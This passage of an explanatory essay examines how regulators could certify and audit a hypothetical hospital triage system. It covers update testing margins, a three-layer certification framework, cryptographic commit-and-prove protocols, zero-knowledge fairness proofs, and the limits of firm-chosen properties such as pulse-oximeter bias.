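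An update can pass its planned tests and still harm some patients. The FDA's patient monitor example allows the new version to detect slightly fewer emergencies than the original, within a margin fixed in advance. Suppose the old triage system recognises 950 of 1,000 urgent patients, the new one recognises 945, and the margin is 2 percentage points. The update passes, but it might have missed 40 patients whom the old system recognised, while catching 35 others. A provider could include change-impact analysis in its protocol so that doctors see those 40 cases before the release.

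The update can also affect other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. An update to the first program follows its plan and improves the risk estimates, but the alarm program may then perform worse, even though it hasn't changed, because the new scores are unlike those it was tested on. Adding the oxygen sensor could cause the same problem if the triage system passes its results to a program that allocates beds. The Act's test is applied to each system separately, so it might find that neither provider has made a substantial modification.

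### A certification framework based on three layers

Both regimes assume that someone can state the system's requirements precisely enough to test it against them. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to work out these requirements for machines that act without human supervision. It divides decision-making into three layers and matches each with suitable kinds of evidence.

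| Layer | What it does | Example from aviation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds directly to the surroundings | Autopilot | Simulation, and mathematical proofs about the controls |
| Rules | Follows written rules in normal situations | Rules of the air | Model checking, theorem proving and automatic inspection of the code |
| Principles | Handles situations that the rules do not cover, or in which it may be right to break them | Airmanship | Model checking if the reasoning is explicit, and test scenarios if it is not |

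In the triage system, the reactions layer contains the software that cleans up the sensor's signal, the rules layer contains the hospital's written protocol, and the principles layer would decide when to depart from that protocol. Adding oxygen saturation certainly changes the signal software and the protocol. The provider would have to repeat the work on the principles layer only if a low reading could justify breaking a rule.

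Fisher and colleagues decide what to test by starting from how authorities license people who do the same job. Software should not simply sit the same exams, because it could memorise every answer without being able to apply any of them. Test scenarios or proofs have to show that it can apply the knowledge. They also want evidence that it ranks rules sensibly. For example, a drone that is about to crash should cross a forbidden boundary into empty land, and tell air traffic control, if it would otherwise come down on a populated area.

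Licensing also relies on a great deal of common sense that somebody has to write down for a machine. No rule tells pilots to keep checking that both wings are attached, because they would notice if one came off. Similarly, a nurse who sees an oxygen reading of 20% from a patient who is chatting happily will realise that the sensor has slipped.

Regulators are responsible for much of this work. Fisher and colleagues ask them to state which rules the system must obey, what overall behaviour they expect, what must never happen, and how busy the system will be. The last item is needed because an air traffic control program could otherwise prevent every collision by keeping all aircraft on the ground, and a triage system could avoid missing any urgent patient by marking everyone as urgent. The regulator therefore has to specify how much traffic the program must handle, or how many patients the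 hospital can treat as urgent at once.

Engineers need to build systems that others can inspect, for instance by keeping high-level decisions separate from low-level control. They also need to check that the model they verified matches the real surroundings. Researchers need ways to turn written standards into formulas. Fisher and colleagues considered this impossible for the standards that existed in 2020, which were written for human readers and needed much interpretation.

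### Proving which rule the firm used

A regulator can often inspect a program in confidence, but patients and the public usually can't. The firm may want to protect a trade secret, and publishing some rules, such as what triggers a tax audit, would help people cheat. Publishing the code is also not enough, because it does not show that the firm actually ran that code.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose a cryptographic solution. Microsoft's *Accountable Algorithms*, the abstract of a talk on the same method, calls it a "commit-and-prove protocol". For the triage system, it could work like this:

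1. **Commit to the rule.** The firm combines its rule f with a long random number r and calculates a short code, C = H(f, r), which it publishes. H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Outsiders cannot recover f from C, and the firm cannot find a different rule that gives the same C.
2. **Approve the rule.** The regulator examines f and r in confidence, recalculates C and confirms that this code belongs to the approved rule.
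3. **Commit to the inputs.** For each patient, the firm publishes a similar code for the readings x and gives the patient the decision y.
4. **Prove the decision.** The firm supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the rule behind C, applied to the readings behind the second code, gives y.
5. **Check the proof.** Anyone can run a public program that accepts or rejects it. The patient can also confirm that the second code matches their own readings.

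If a dispute reaches court, a judge can order the firm to reveal f and r, and the published code shows whether it has handed over the right rule. When a decision involves chance, as in a visa lottery, the protocol also has to stop officials from choosing convenient random numbers.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, the firm claims it can colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match, but wants to keep the colouring secret. It swaps the three colours at random and puts each region's colour in a sealed envelope. The checker chooses one border and opens the envelopes for the regions on either side. If the colours match, the firm has no valid colouring. If they differ, the checker learns nothing about the original colours, because the firm swapped them at random.

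The firm and the checker then repeat this with a new swap. If no valid colouring exists, at least one border must have matching colours on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, a cheating firm has at most a 99% chance of passing each round, and at most a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 23,000, of passing 1,000 rounds. Programmers can translate the statement "this hidden rule turns these hidden readings into this decision" into a map-colouring problem, although practical systems use much faster methods.

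The protocol would detect an unapproved input because any change to f changes C, but it would also flag a corrected spelling mistake. To show that an update is harmless, the firm would have to prove a property of the rule itself, such as f′(x, 98) = f(x) for every x, which means that patients with a normal oxygen reading of 98% get the same decisions as before.

The proof, like a model-checking result, does not show that the readings are accurate. The firm could also leave some decisions out of the record, unless every patient expects a proof.

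*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies similar tools to secret surveillance orders. In its proposed system, judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their actions and prove that those actions are consistent. They can also calculate joint statistics without revealing individual cases.

### Proofs that a secret model is fair

Newer systems prove both that the firm used a hidden model and that the model has some desirable property. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) combines zero-knowledge proofs with a method for certifying the fairness of neural networks, so the public can check the result while the network stays confidential.

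*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) covers any classifier that scores people and compares each score with a threshold. The firm trains the model by any method, commits to the model and a set of test cases, and adjusts the decisions until they are fair on those cases. It then proves in zero knowledge that the adjusted model meets the chosen fairness measure.

Running a large model inside a zero-knowledge proof for every test case is slow. *FairZK* (2025) avoids this by calculating fairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

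One quantity it uses is the spectral norm of a layer's weights, which is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a change in its input. Suppose three layers have norms of 2, 1.5 and 1, and the steps between them do not magnify changes. A change of 0.1 in the input can then change the final score by at most 0.1 × 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.3.

FairZK's model is far larger than the 50-neuron networks on which PyFair failed to complete a proof of independence, but FairZK proves only a limit on how far scores can move. This is weaker than independence because decisions near the pass mark can still change. A firm can use cryptography to hide a proof from outsiders, but it still has to find a property it can prove.

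### Who chooses what to prove

Supporters consider these proofs better evidence than a firm's own assurances or a published copy of its code. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a blog post summarising the work of Kroll and colleagues, recommends that policymakers think in terms of invariants, which are facts about a system that hold whatever the input, including any design constraint it always meets. Designers would build the system so that overseers could establish those facts even if the rest of the system stayed secret.

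The main objection is that the firm may choose the property, the model and the data. Suppose it certifies the triage system on patients from a heart clinic, and promises that the shares of urgent patients it recognises in groups A and B will differ by no more than 2 percentage points. In these invented figures, it is worse at recognising lung problems in group B:

| | Heart problems | Lung problems | Clinic data (5% lung problems) | Emergency department (50% lung problems) |
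|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Group B | 90% | 60% | 88.5% | 75% |
| Gap | 0 | 30 points | 1.5 points | 15 points |

The firm can honestly prove that the gap is below 2 points on the clinic data, but an emergency patient who sees the certificate will get the wrong impression. The firm could also certify one model and use another, unless it attaches a proof to each decision as in the protocol above.

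In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, her reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) objects that constraints fixed in advance cannot guarantee that a system is free of bias, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code.

One reply to the first objection is that public bodies could write the properties and supply the test data. If that data included cases from the emergency department, the firm in the example would not get its certificate. Legislators have already written something close to a formal property, since the ban on weighing personal characteristics in car accidents is nearly an independence constraint. But they did not define "personal characteristics", and a proof tool would need a definition.

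Public bodies can also be slow. The Digital Omnibus cites late technical standards as one reason the AI Act had become harder to comply with than expected, and the European Union postponed the Annex III requirements by 16 months. A regulator that waits for perfect formulas may have nothing to enforce in the meantime. It could instead start with a few narrow properties, such as "a missing oxygen reading never makes a patient less urgent", and leave the rest to ordinary testing.

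Comparing groups also requires data about who belongs to them. The Digital Omnibus lets more firms process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Orrick notes that the amendment does not make anyone look for bias. A public body would therefore have to require the comparison separately.

Even a property written by a public body can be the wrong one, which is a failure of validation, not verification. Suppose the regulator requires that a patient's race never affect triage, and the firm proves that its system complies. Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen saturation through the skin, tend to read too high for people with darker skin. Two patients might both have a true level of 88%, but the device reads 88% for one and 92% for the other, who has darker skin. If the system marks everyone below 90% as urgent,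 it will miss the second patient, even though it has no information about race and applies the approved rule correctly.

This is the kind of case Kim has in mind, because the code contains no error. The hospital could discover the problem by comparing oximeter readings with blood tests for patients of different skin colours. A regulator could make that comparison a condition of approving the new input.
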